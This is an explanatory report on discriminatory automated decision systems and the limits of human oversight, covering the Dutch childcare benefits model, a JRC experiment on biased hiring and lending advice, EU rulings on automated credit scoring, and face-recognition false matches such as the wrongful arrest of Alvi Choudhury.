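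Others besides Palmen also raised the alarm. An employee who handled objections from 2014 to 2016 later told parliament that he had repeatedly warned his supervisor about decisions without a sound legal basis. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families from the Eindhoven case and recommended compensation.

Outside supervisors also depended on the tax authority to answer honestly. After a tip-off in April 2017, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), asked whether the tax authority used nationality to select parents for extra checks, and in July 2017 the tax authority replied that it did not. According to the AP, the tax authority's head of benefits corrected this only in April 2019, six months after the childcare model had stopped using the nationality indicator. If the first answer had been correct, the AP could have acted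 while the model was still giving parents higher scores because of their nationality.

### Separating the causes

The model affected who had to prove their entitlement. Without it, the mother in the example might have received her extra hours without being questioned. The authority also selected parents in other ways. One check, "high benefit, high risk", selected parents who received large sums. These parents often had low incomes, because parents with low incomes get the largest refunds.

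Separately, the all-or-nothing recovery rule turned an unpaid €300 into a debt of €19,200. The tax authority used similar models to select rent and childcare benefit applications, but the selected childcare applications led to the "intent or gross negligence" label far more often. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports that 3,085 of 26,054 selected childcare applications (11.8%) led to the label, compared with 612 of 66,828 rent applications (0.9%). The study suggests that this may be because a debt above a certain amount at times triggered the label automatically. The two benefits also had different recipients and conditions, so the gap does not measure the effect of the recovery rule alone.

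Officials' assumptions about fraud made matters worse. In many of the group investigations, the authority presumed that 80% of the parents were fraudsters, without figures to support this. Amnesty International adds that the authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to demand large repayments. The model was supposed to find mistakes of any kind, but a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. An official who expects fraud may read a missing receipt as a sign of guilt instead of phoning the parent to ask about it.

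The courts alone could have limited the damage. If the Council of State had ruled in 2014 that repayment demands must be proportionate, the mother would have had a good chance of reducing her debt to €288. Few parents reached a court, but a ruling from the highest court would also have applied to those who never appealed.

These causes multiplied each other's effects, so nobody can assign each one a percentage of the harm. If a discriminatory selection had led only to a phone call and a bill for €288, it would still have been unlawful, but it would not have ruined a family. The recovery rule had already ruined families before 2013, without any model.

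### How much of the harm came from the model

The study of the files includes counts for everyone the model selected.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications selected | Almost 93,000 |
| Of which for childcare benefit | About 26,000 |
| Applications that officials reduced or stopped | 60–70% |
| Objections | 3,700 |
| Court appeals | 334 |
| People selected | More than 80,000 |
| People also recognised as victims of the scandal | About 5,500 |

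The high share of reduced or stopped benefits does not prove that the model was accurate. Officials applied strict rules, sometimes lost documents and rarely sent reminders, so some of the "incorrect" applications may have been correct. The study did not assess whether individual decisions were right.

The 5,500 recognised victims who had been through the model's selection give a rough idea of how many people it could have harmed directly. They make up about a fifth of the parents wrongly accused, if that total was about 26,000. But the two numbers come from different counts, and some of the 5,500 may have been harmed by another check in another year. Most of the other victims must have entered the process by a different route, such as a group investigation or an ordinary check, and some had received their repayment demands before the model existed.

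The model may also have had indirect effects. In 2022 the Ministry of Finance discovered that staff had added the model's scores to the information used in group fraud investigations, contrary to what the ministry had told parliament a few months earlier. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that using the scores in joint projects with other organisations had not directly caused benefits to be reduced or stopped. It is harder to tell whether a high score made an investigator more suspicious of a parent.

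The 2024 study also compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model had selected them. Officials had phoned somebody in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Among the childcare cases, excluding a group chosen because they were victims, 146 of 500 parents selected by the model were recognised victims, as were 145 of 500 selected by the "high benefit, high risk" check. The comparison for rent benefit was less useful because many of the other cases had received no manual review.

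Tax authority staff collected the data, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The study sampled fixed numbers of benefits that officials had stopped, reduced, left unchanged or increased. It can therefore show how officials handled similar cases, but not whether selection by the model made a bad outcome more likely. If the whole process was harsh, parents who would not have been reviewed if they had Dutch nationality were disadvantaged by being selected, even if officials then treated all selected parents equally.

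### Rights, fines and compensation

The model interfered most clearly with the rights to non-discrimination and data protection. The data protection authority found that using nationality, both in the model and in investigations of organised fraud, broke Dutch privacy law until 25 May 2018 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation after that. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma and had violated the right to respect for private life.

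The harm to family life came mainly from the debts that followed, so the recovery rule caused much of it. The right to an effective remedy requires more than the chance to file an objection, because parents cannot answer the accusation if they do not know which document is missing, or challenge their selection as discriminatory if they have never heard of the model.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022, it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The money from both fines stayed within the state, and none of it went to the parents.

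Annex III, point 5(a), of the AI Act covers AI systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Dutch model learned its weights from examples, so it fits the Act's definition of an AI system more easily than VioGén does. A provider would have a weak argument that the model only chose applications for review and did not assess eligibility, because its score could delay a payment and start the process that ended in a repayment demand.

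By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 had received €30,000 or more, according to Amnesty International. Amnesty criticised the compensation scheme for paying a fixed amount without compensating parents for the discrimination. In December 2024, the government had still not decided whether people should receive something solely because the model had selected them.

The compensation programme was still running in 2026. The government had aimed to finish it by 2027, but an emergency committee warned in January 2025 that the existing approach would take another 15 to 20 years. The committee recommended handing most of the work to a private foundation because it thought government agencies were not generous enough to set the compensation amounts. Sandra Palmen has been the minister in charge of the programme since December 2024, apart from a short break in 2025.

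## Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

The Dutch officials who reviewed benefit applications did not know that nationality had raised some parents' scores. In an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, hiring and banking professionals were told that their software took gender and nationality into account. They followed its recommendations as often as other participants followed those of software that ignored both. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full.

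### How the researchers built the two systems

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, they recruited 528 members of the public, 274 in Italy and 254 in Germany, and gave them two tasks. The first stood in for performance at work. People had five minutes to work out as many sums of four small numbers as they could, and they averaged 61. The second task stood in for reliability as a borrower. People imagined borrowing 100 points, which an investment would turn into 300, and decided how much to give back. They could keep everything, but on average they returned 108 points.

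The researchers then trained software to predict who would be among the top 30% in each task. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, a score for motivation and self-confidence (the "interview score"), gender and nationality. It gave a lot of weight to being a man and a little to being German. The "fair" AI used the same characteristics except gender and nationality.

"Fair" here means only that the researchers removed gender and nationality from the data. They had first tried a standard method that adjusts the training data to reduce bias, but it did not protect both characteristics at the same time. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, call removing such data "fairness through unawareness" and warn that it can be misleading. If men in the data earn more than women, software that rewards a high income can still favour men even without data on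 gender. Experts whom the JRC invited to discuss the results raised the same doubt.

### What the professionals had to decide

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals took part, half from human resources and half from banking, with roughly equal numbers in Germany and Italy. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, and in most pairs the applicants differed in gender or nationality. Participants with an AI also saw its grade for each characteristic and for the applicant overall.

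Before participants started, the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and those with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. Every participant was paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done in the sums or how much that person had repaid. Participants therefore had a financial incentive to pick strong applicants but none to treat applicants equally.

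### Whether they corrected the bias

The advice had little influence. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often, but they found no difference. The EU Policy Lab, the JRC team behind the study, has summarised the results in two ways, both consistent with the data. Its early summary (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that overseers had largely ignored the advice, while its later one (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow either AI.

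The generic AI still shifted decisions towards its own bias. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, choosing the woman in about 54% of mixed pairs when the applicants were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. Choices also moved towards men with the generic AI, but the published accounts differ on how far. The report's summary and the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describe a new bias against women. The report's detailed results describe a weaker bias against men overall, which turned into a bias against women only among male participants.

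The results on nationality are clearer. Participants chose Italian applicants less often with the generic AI than without it. German participants remained biased against Italians even when they used the fair AI, which ignored nationality.

The gender result also shows how two biases can hide each other. The participants favoured women and the generic AI favoured men, so together they could produce a more even split than the participants alone. A company that looked only at the final numbers might conclude that the software was harmless, but the same software would increase the bias in a company whose recruiters already preferred men.

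Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers accept biased advice more readily when it matches their own preferences, but their evidence is mixed. The generic AI did push male participants further towards male applicants than it pushed female participants. However, Italians had generally said they preferred applicants from their own country, and Gaudeul and colleagues report in one place that the AI turned Italians against Italian applicants more than it did Germans, and in another place that the opposite happened.

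The researchers also tested whether accurate advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager hires the man unless the woman is at least two points better. If the woman deserves a seven and the man a six, a perfectly accurate AI shows a gap of one point, and the manager hires the man. Without the AI, the manager might misjudge them as an eight and a five and hire the woman. The researchers found no sign of this effect. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

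### The price of ignoring the advice

Participants would have earned more by following either AI. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI graded higher.

| Task and AI | Average result of chosen applicants | Average result of recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
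| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |

People without AI did about as well (59.1 sums and 109.1 points), no better than choosing at random. The generic AI's recommendations were the most profitable, so an overseer who rejected them to avoid discriminating would have given up money. However, the software was trained on results from the same group the applicants came from, so its advantage could be much smaller with people whose results were not in its training data.

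The experiment is a limited test of human oversight because nobody asked the participants to look for discrimination or correct it, whereas an overseer under the AI Act would have that task and perhaps training for it. The study also cannot give a detection rate, since the researchers did not mark any recommendation as discriminatory. But it shows that a warning alone achieved little, as participants rated the two AIs as equally fair even though they had read how each one worked. How much participants said they had relied on the AI also had no clear connection with how often they followed it, so a bank could learn little about its staff's reliance on an AI by asking them.

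### What they said in interviews

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, all volunteers. The report's two lists of interviewees differ on whether the Germans worked in human resources or banking, so the interviews cannot be used to compare the two professions.

Interviewees generally put their employer's interests first. Several would follow a company policy that favoured certain applicants, and some accepted discriminatory advice if it served the company's strategy. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had any procedure for preventing discrimination, particularly by AI.

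They were more confident in their own judgement. They thought they could assess motivation and personal circumstances better than software, and doubted that an AI could score an interview. They may be right, but personal impressions can also be prejudiced, and participants in the experiment had picked applicants no better than chance. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. A lender may wait years for that feedback, and never gets it for applicants it refuses.

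### Why a single refusal looks defensible

A bank's software might deduct points for a career break, so that a woman who spent two years caring for a child scores 590, just below the minimum of 600. The loan officer sees a short recent work history and modest savings. Both are true and relevant to whether she can repay, so he confirms the refusal, as he would for a man with the same file.

Now suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and that 900 in each group would repay. All the numbers are invented.

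| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 300 | 200 |
| Refused, although they would have repaid | 220 | 130 |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 24.4% | 14.4% |

If the bank refused reliable women at the same rate as reliable men, it would refuse 130 of them instead of 220. The extra 90 women are refused because of how the software treats career breaks. As with the hiring tool described earlier, the individual files do not show which women these are.

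The loan officer is unlikely to notice the pattern even if he keeps count. Suppose he handles applications from 100 women and 100 men, and refuses 30 of the women and 20 of the men. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. With 1,000 applications from each group and the same refusal rates, chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation. An officer who reviews only refusals cannot compare the rates at all, because he does not know how many women and men applied.

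The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot see the last two rows of the table. It does know that it refused 30% of women and 20% of men, and that 20 of the 700 women it approved (2.9%) and 30 of the 800 men (3.8%) failed to repay. The lower default rate among women suggests that the bank applied a stricter standard to them, although the two groups could differ in other ways. To test this, the bank could approve a random sample of applicants just below the limit and see how many repay, but it would have to accept some losses.

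Unequal refusal rates do not always mean that the software treats reliable borrowers unequally. If only 800 of the women would repay, software that approved exactly the right people would refuse 20% of women and 10% of men. It would fail demographic parity, which Teodorescu and colleagues define as the same rate of positive predictions in each group. But it would meet the standard of equal opportunity, which requires the same rate only among people who merit a positive result, here the reliable borrowers. The software in the career-break example fails both tests.

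Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage can be indirect discrimination unless the organisation can justify it. If the bank argued that career breaks predict missed payments, it would need evidence that they do and that no less harmful method would predict repayment well enough, neither of which a loan officer can establish from a single file.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

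The woman in the example might at least want a person to have judged her application. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

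Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* says the word "solely" in Article 22 had long been a concern. A bank could have an employee approve each automated refusal and claim that a person had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a version of this problem in December 2023. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises the facts. A lender denied credit to a consumer because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and delete data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no further action, so the consumer went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the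 score was itself an automated decision.

According to the South African law firm Michalsons, the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score automatically is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The court gave two main reasons, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law. First, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score largely determined the outcome. Second, a narrower reading would have left a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but the rules for automated decisions would not require it to explain.

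Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 as well as the lender. This is awkward for the agency because it does not control how banks use its scores. One bank might refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, and another only 60. The same score would probably count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second. The court did not say whether it would count at a rate in between, such as 85.

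The CJEU also did not declare credit scoring illegal. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German law on scoring was a valid exception to Article 22.

The CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA scores could extend to hiring. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts information from CVs, scores applicants against the job description and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice. If the recruiter reads only the shortlist, no person considers the applicants left off it. For them, the software's ranking has much the same effect as a poor SCHUFA score, although the CJEU has not ruled on such a case.

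### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025, the CJEU clarified what people can find out about an automated score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had reached its result.

The court held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling them how much different personal data would have changed the result may be sufficient. The woman in the example could learn that without the career break she would have scored 612 and received the loan. If the break was recorded in error, she could then have the record corrected.

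Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold the explanation just by calling it a trade secret. An agency that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation.

An explanation helps with errors in a single file, but the woman would not learn from it that the bank refuses 30% of women and 20% of men. The judgment does not require lenders to disclose such rates. She would know that the bank refused her loan because of her career break, but could only suspect that it refused many other women for the same reason.

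### What a bank would have to show

To keep its lending outside Article 22, a bank must show that its staff have real influence over the outcome. Joint guidelines from European data protection authorities, revised in 2018, say that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after automated fraud checks. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

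The bank's records would be more convincing than a written policy. They could show that the loan officer saw the woman's income and payment history as well as her score, that he could approve her loan without asking a manager for an exception, and how long he spent on her application. An officer who confirms 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read a file and consider an objection.

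The bank would also need to count how often officers approve applicants with poor scores. If they almost never do, the bank looks much like the ones in the SCHUFA case. It could argue that the officers had examined every file properly and that the scores were right. It is unclear from the judgment whether this argument would succeed, because the court looked at how strongly the score affected the outcome and did not examine the quality of a bank's review. The bank's best evidence would be cases in which an officer found something the score did not reflect and changed the result.

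A bank could pass this test and still discriminate, because Article 22 concerns whether a person had a real say in the decision, and a biased person can have one. In the JRC experiment, participants rejected even the AI's strongest recommendations about 45% of the time, so their decisions were not based on the software alone. The generic AI nevertheless made them less likely to choose Italians.

### Changes to Article 22

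In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The draft lists when organisations may make fully automated decisions, whereas the current article starts from a right not to be subject to them. The decisions must still be based on a contract, a law or explicit consent. But a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a consumer can argue that a bank doesn't need full automation if its staff could assess the loan.

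The proposal would therefore make automated lending easier to justify, but it keeps the words "based solely on automated processing" and does not rule out treating a credit score as a decision, so the SCHUFA ruling would still matter for deciding when the rules apply. The existing text remains in force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt a new one. The separate law that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not change Article 22.

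The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers more protection than Article 22 of the GDPR. If a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for an explanation, respond to it and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. A bank cannot avoid these duties by having an employee make the final decision, because they apply even when the process is only partly automated. The directive covers only consumer credit, so a job applicant whom software has left off a shortlist still has to rely on Article 22.

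## False matches in face recognition and passenger screening

A police officer who checks a face match has both photographs on the screen, whereas a loan officer cannot see from a single file that software treats women unfairly. But checking a face match is harder than it looks, because people recognise friends and relatives well but do much worse with strangers. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, put the average error rate at 20% to 30% even under good conditions, and note that people who compare faces for a living can be no better than novices.

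### How a search produces false matches

Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates a similarity score for any two faces. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The system in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) gave scores from −0.1 to 1 and treated anything over 0.3 as a match. With a higher threshold, a system reports fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

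A passport gate compares a traveller's face with one passport photo, while a police search compares a face with every photo in a database, and each comparison is another chance for a false match. If the database holds M photos and a stranger's photo has a probability f of scoring above the match threshold, a search returns M·f false matches on average.

Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos. The table combines these two figures with invented ones and assumes that the wanted person is in the database in half of the searches.

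| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a stranger's photo matches | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Share of wanted people in the database whom the search finds | 90% | 70% |
| True matches per month | 11,250 | 8,750 |
| False matches per month | 475,000 | 4,750 |
| **Share of matches that are true** | **2.3%** | **64.8%** |

Even an error rate of one in a million produces 19 false matches per search when the database holds 19 million photos. The stricter threshold removes 99% of the false matches but also loses 2,500 true ones, and over a third of the remaining matches are still false. Doubling the database would double the false matches, but it would add true matches only if the new photos included people the police were looking for.

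Live face recognition cameras compare a large crowd with a short list of wanted people, so even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Wilding and Booth report that Thames Valley Police's cameras have captured about 100,000 faces and led to six arrests. Suppose ten wanted people were in that crowd, the cameras recognised nine of them, and one in 1,000 of the other passers-by set off a false alert. The police would then get about 100 false alerts and nine true ones.

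Some systems return a list of candidates even when the resemblance is weak. The Italian police system always returns the 50 most similar photos from a database of more than 10 million, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026). If each person has only one photo in the database, at least 49 of the 50 candidates are the wrong person. The operator decides whether any of them is a match.

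False matches may also affect some groups far more than others. Tests commissioned by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, found that the national police system, at certain settings, had false positive rates of 5.5% for black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. If these are shares of searches, about 40 of every 1,000 searches for Asian people who are not in the database would produce a false match, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for white people. The person who checks the match may add to the disparity, since people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they have less experience with.

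### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited, about 100 miles from his home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth report the case from police documents and Choudhury's own account.

Thames Valley Police had CCTV footage of a man suspected of a £3,000 burglary. The national system matched the suspect with a photo of Choudhury taken in 2021, when police wrongly arrested Choudhury after somebody attacked him on a night out. They had released him without further action but kept the photo.

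Under police guidance, a face match is intelligence, not fact, so somebody has to confirm it. The investigating officers compared the images and concluded they showed the same man. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and that the two of them had little in common except curly hair.

The police had another chance to catch the mistake when they came to Choudhury's home on 8 January, the date given in Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. He offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. They could have used it to check the match without relying on his face, but they took him into custody anyway.

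Police released Choudhury at two in the morning, after holding him for almost ten hours. According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they had known he was not the suspect after looking at the footage and his picture. If so, a visual check caught the error, but only once he was in a cell.

Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Choudhury did not learn that a face search had led to his arrest until he complained. Thames Valley Police admitted to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It apologised for the distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful, because officers had made their own visual assessment. Choudhury's lawyers are seeking damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law.

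The police now have a second photo of him, and he fears it will lead to more false matches. An officer told him there was no need to raise his case as part of "wider organisational learning", because the force was already reviewing its use of face recognition.

When the Home Office test results came out in December 2025, the elected commissioners who oversee the police said there was no evidence that the system had harmed anyone, and that this was "more by luck than design". Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), replies in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the luck has now run out. Wilding and Booth also report that South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after using face recognition and held for 13 hours. Choudhury wants the police to be more open about how many such arrests they have made, a figure needed to work out how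 often visual checks fail.

### Whether a match changes what people see

Thames Valley Police's defence relies on the officers' own assessment, but the officers made it after the software had picked out Choudhury. Several experiments have tested whether knowing the software's result changes how people compare two faces.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) analysed the answers of 343 volunteers who each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Half of the labels were wrong. Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person in 19% of cases without a label, 25% when the label was "same person" and 17% when it was "different people".

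The labels shifted volunteers' criterion for calling two faces a match, but did not measurably affect how well the volunteers told faces apart (their sensitivity). Labels from a person had as much effect as labels from a computer.

A difference of eight percentage points is small compared with the effect of wrong advice on radiologists. But real systems are right far more often than these labels were, which gives people more reason to follow them. Hua and colleagues tested a more realistic simulated system, which their 129 participants knew was right 92.3% of the time. Participants judged 78 pairs of faces alone, then saw the system's verdicts and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own, so they must have overruled many correct verdicts.

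On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer made participants less accurate. Those who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain. The photos disappeared before the system's answer was shown, so participants could not check them again. A police officer can look at the photos again, which may make it easier to reject a wrong match.

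People may also judge better if they see the similarity score, not just the verdict. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, participants were more inclined to declare a match when they saw only "match" or "mismatch" than when they saw a score. A reviewer can tell from a score just above the threshold that the match is weak, but not from the word "match" alone. The system made no errors on the faces in these experiments, so they do not show whether a score helps people catch false matches.

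Reviewers may also have to choose from a list that doesn't include the wanted person. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a photo of a criminal alongside three candidates. All three candidates were presumably innocent, but 74% of participants picked one. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the criminal, but they were no more likely to pick him.

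In a second task, the researchers told participants that one randomly chosen candidate had committed similar crimes before. Of the participants who picked somebody, 51.2% picked him, compared with about 33% expected by chance. This task used black faces and the first used white faces, so ethnicity, rather than the kind of information, may explain the difference between the two results. Still, an officer who sees a custody photo already knows that the police once arrested this person, even if, like Choudhury, he had done nothing wrong.

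Naser and colleagues gave 180 untrained participants lists of 50 faces, as in the Italian police system. When the wanted person was not on the list, participants wrongly picked someone in 28% to 41% of cases, depending on how many faces they saw at once. Showing similarity percentages did not significantly change how often they made this error.

### Adding a second reviewer

Article 14(5) of the AI Act is meant to catch false matches in remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. According to the European Commission's page, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover passport gates that only check whether travellers match their own passports.

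How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether both make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses a share m of false matches, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m).

The table shows what happens to 1,000 false matches if each reviewer misses 30%.

| Reviewers | False matches that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 (30%) |
| Two, independent (ρ = 0) | 90 (9%) |
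| Two, with a correlation of 0.25 | 143 (14.3%) |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 195 (19.5%) |
| Two, who always miss the same ones (ρ = 1) | 300 (30%) |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 65% of the false matches that the first missed. The second check still prevents 105 errors, half as many as it would if the reviewers' errors were independent. The assumed 30% error rate is not extreme. Stewart and Kukucka cite average error rates of around 30% for professional examiners in simulated searches, though these include mistakes other than accepting false matches.

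Some correlation is almost inevitable, because both reviewers look at the same two faces, which the software selected for their similarity. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the average ratings that separate groups of people gave to the same pairs. This shows that people tend to find the same pairs confusing, but it is not a value for ρ, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Howard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairs of people did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

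The correlation will be higher still if the second reviewer knows that the first has confirmed the match, since Howard and colleagues found that labels from another person influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer. Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify the match "separately" but does not specify whether one may know the other's conclusion. Stewart and Kukucka recommend keeping the second reviewer unaware of the first's conclusion, and also suggest hiding the similarity scores until reviewers have recorded a decision. Mueller and colleagues advise showing scores instead of bare verdicts, which is compatible with this suggestion as long as the scores are shown after the decision.

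Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of them, two independent reviewers will reject 36%, and two whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 will reject 28%. A police force might accept that some real suspects would go free in order to avoid wrongful arrests.

The rule in Article 14(5) does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are therefore not exempt automatically. Where such a law exists, however, one reviewer is enough, even though a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

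### Decisions based solely on a match

Article 26(10) gives suspects some protection even where the two-person rule does not apply. It covers "post-remote" identification, in which police search for a face in recorded images after the event, as Thames Valley Police did. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

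A police search must also be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person. If police use the system to look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation within 48 hours from a court or an authority whose decisions can be independently reviewed. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time, provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

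The Act does not govern British police, but Choudhury's case shows how these rules might work once they take effect in December 2027. A force in an EU country that used face recognition to identify an unknown burglar in CCTV footage would probably not need authorisation. An arrest has an adverse legal effect, so the force could not base it on the match alone. It would presumably argue, as Thames Valley Police did, that officers had compared the images themselves.

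Whether that is enough depends on how courts read the word "solely". If they follow the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, a police force whose officers confirm nearly every match would have a weak defence. Its defence would be stronger if officers had looked for evidence besides the face, such as where the suspect was on the day of the crime. Police must also record each search in the case file, so a data protection authority could later examine how they used the result.

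### How review corrects airline passenger data

Human review seems to catch most false matches in airline passenger screening. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to national authorities, which use software to compare it with databases and preset criteria to look for people linked to terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that a person must then review each positive match individually.

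The Belgian association Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's passenger name record (PNR) law. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the EU examined false matches and the safeguards against them (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2022). According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the court cited a European Commission finding that the software wrongly identified five out of six people it flagged.

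If reviewers found these errors, they would have cleared 500 of the 600 flagged passengers. Even if all of the other 100 were also false matches, the reviewers would have caught 83% of the errors. The true rate could be lower if they also cleared some people who should have stayed under suspicion.

The reviewers probably have two advantages over an officer who checks a face match. They know that most matches are false, so they have little reason to trust the next one. They may also have information that the software did not use. If a passenger has the same name as a wanted person, a different date of birth or passport number can show that they are different people. An officer who compares two similar faces, however, is repeating the software's task. Nobody has tested how much each advantage contributes.

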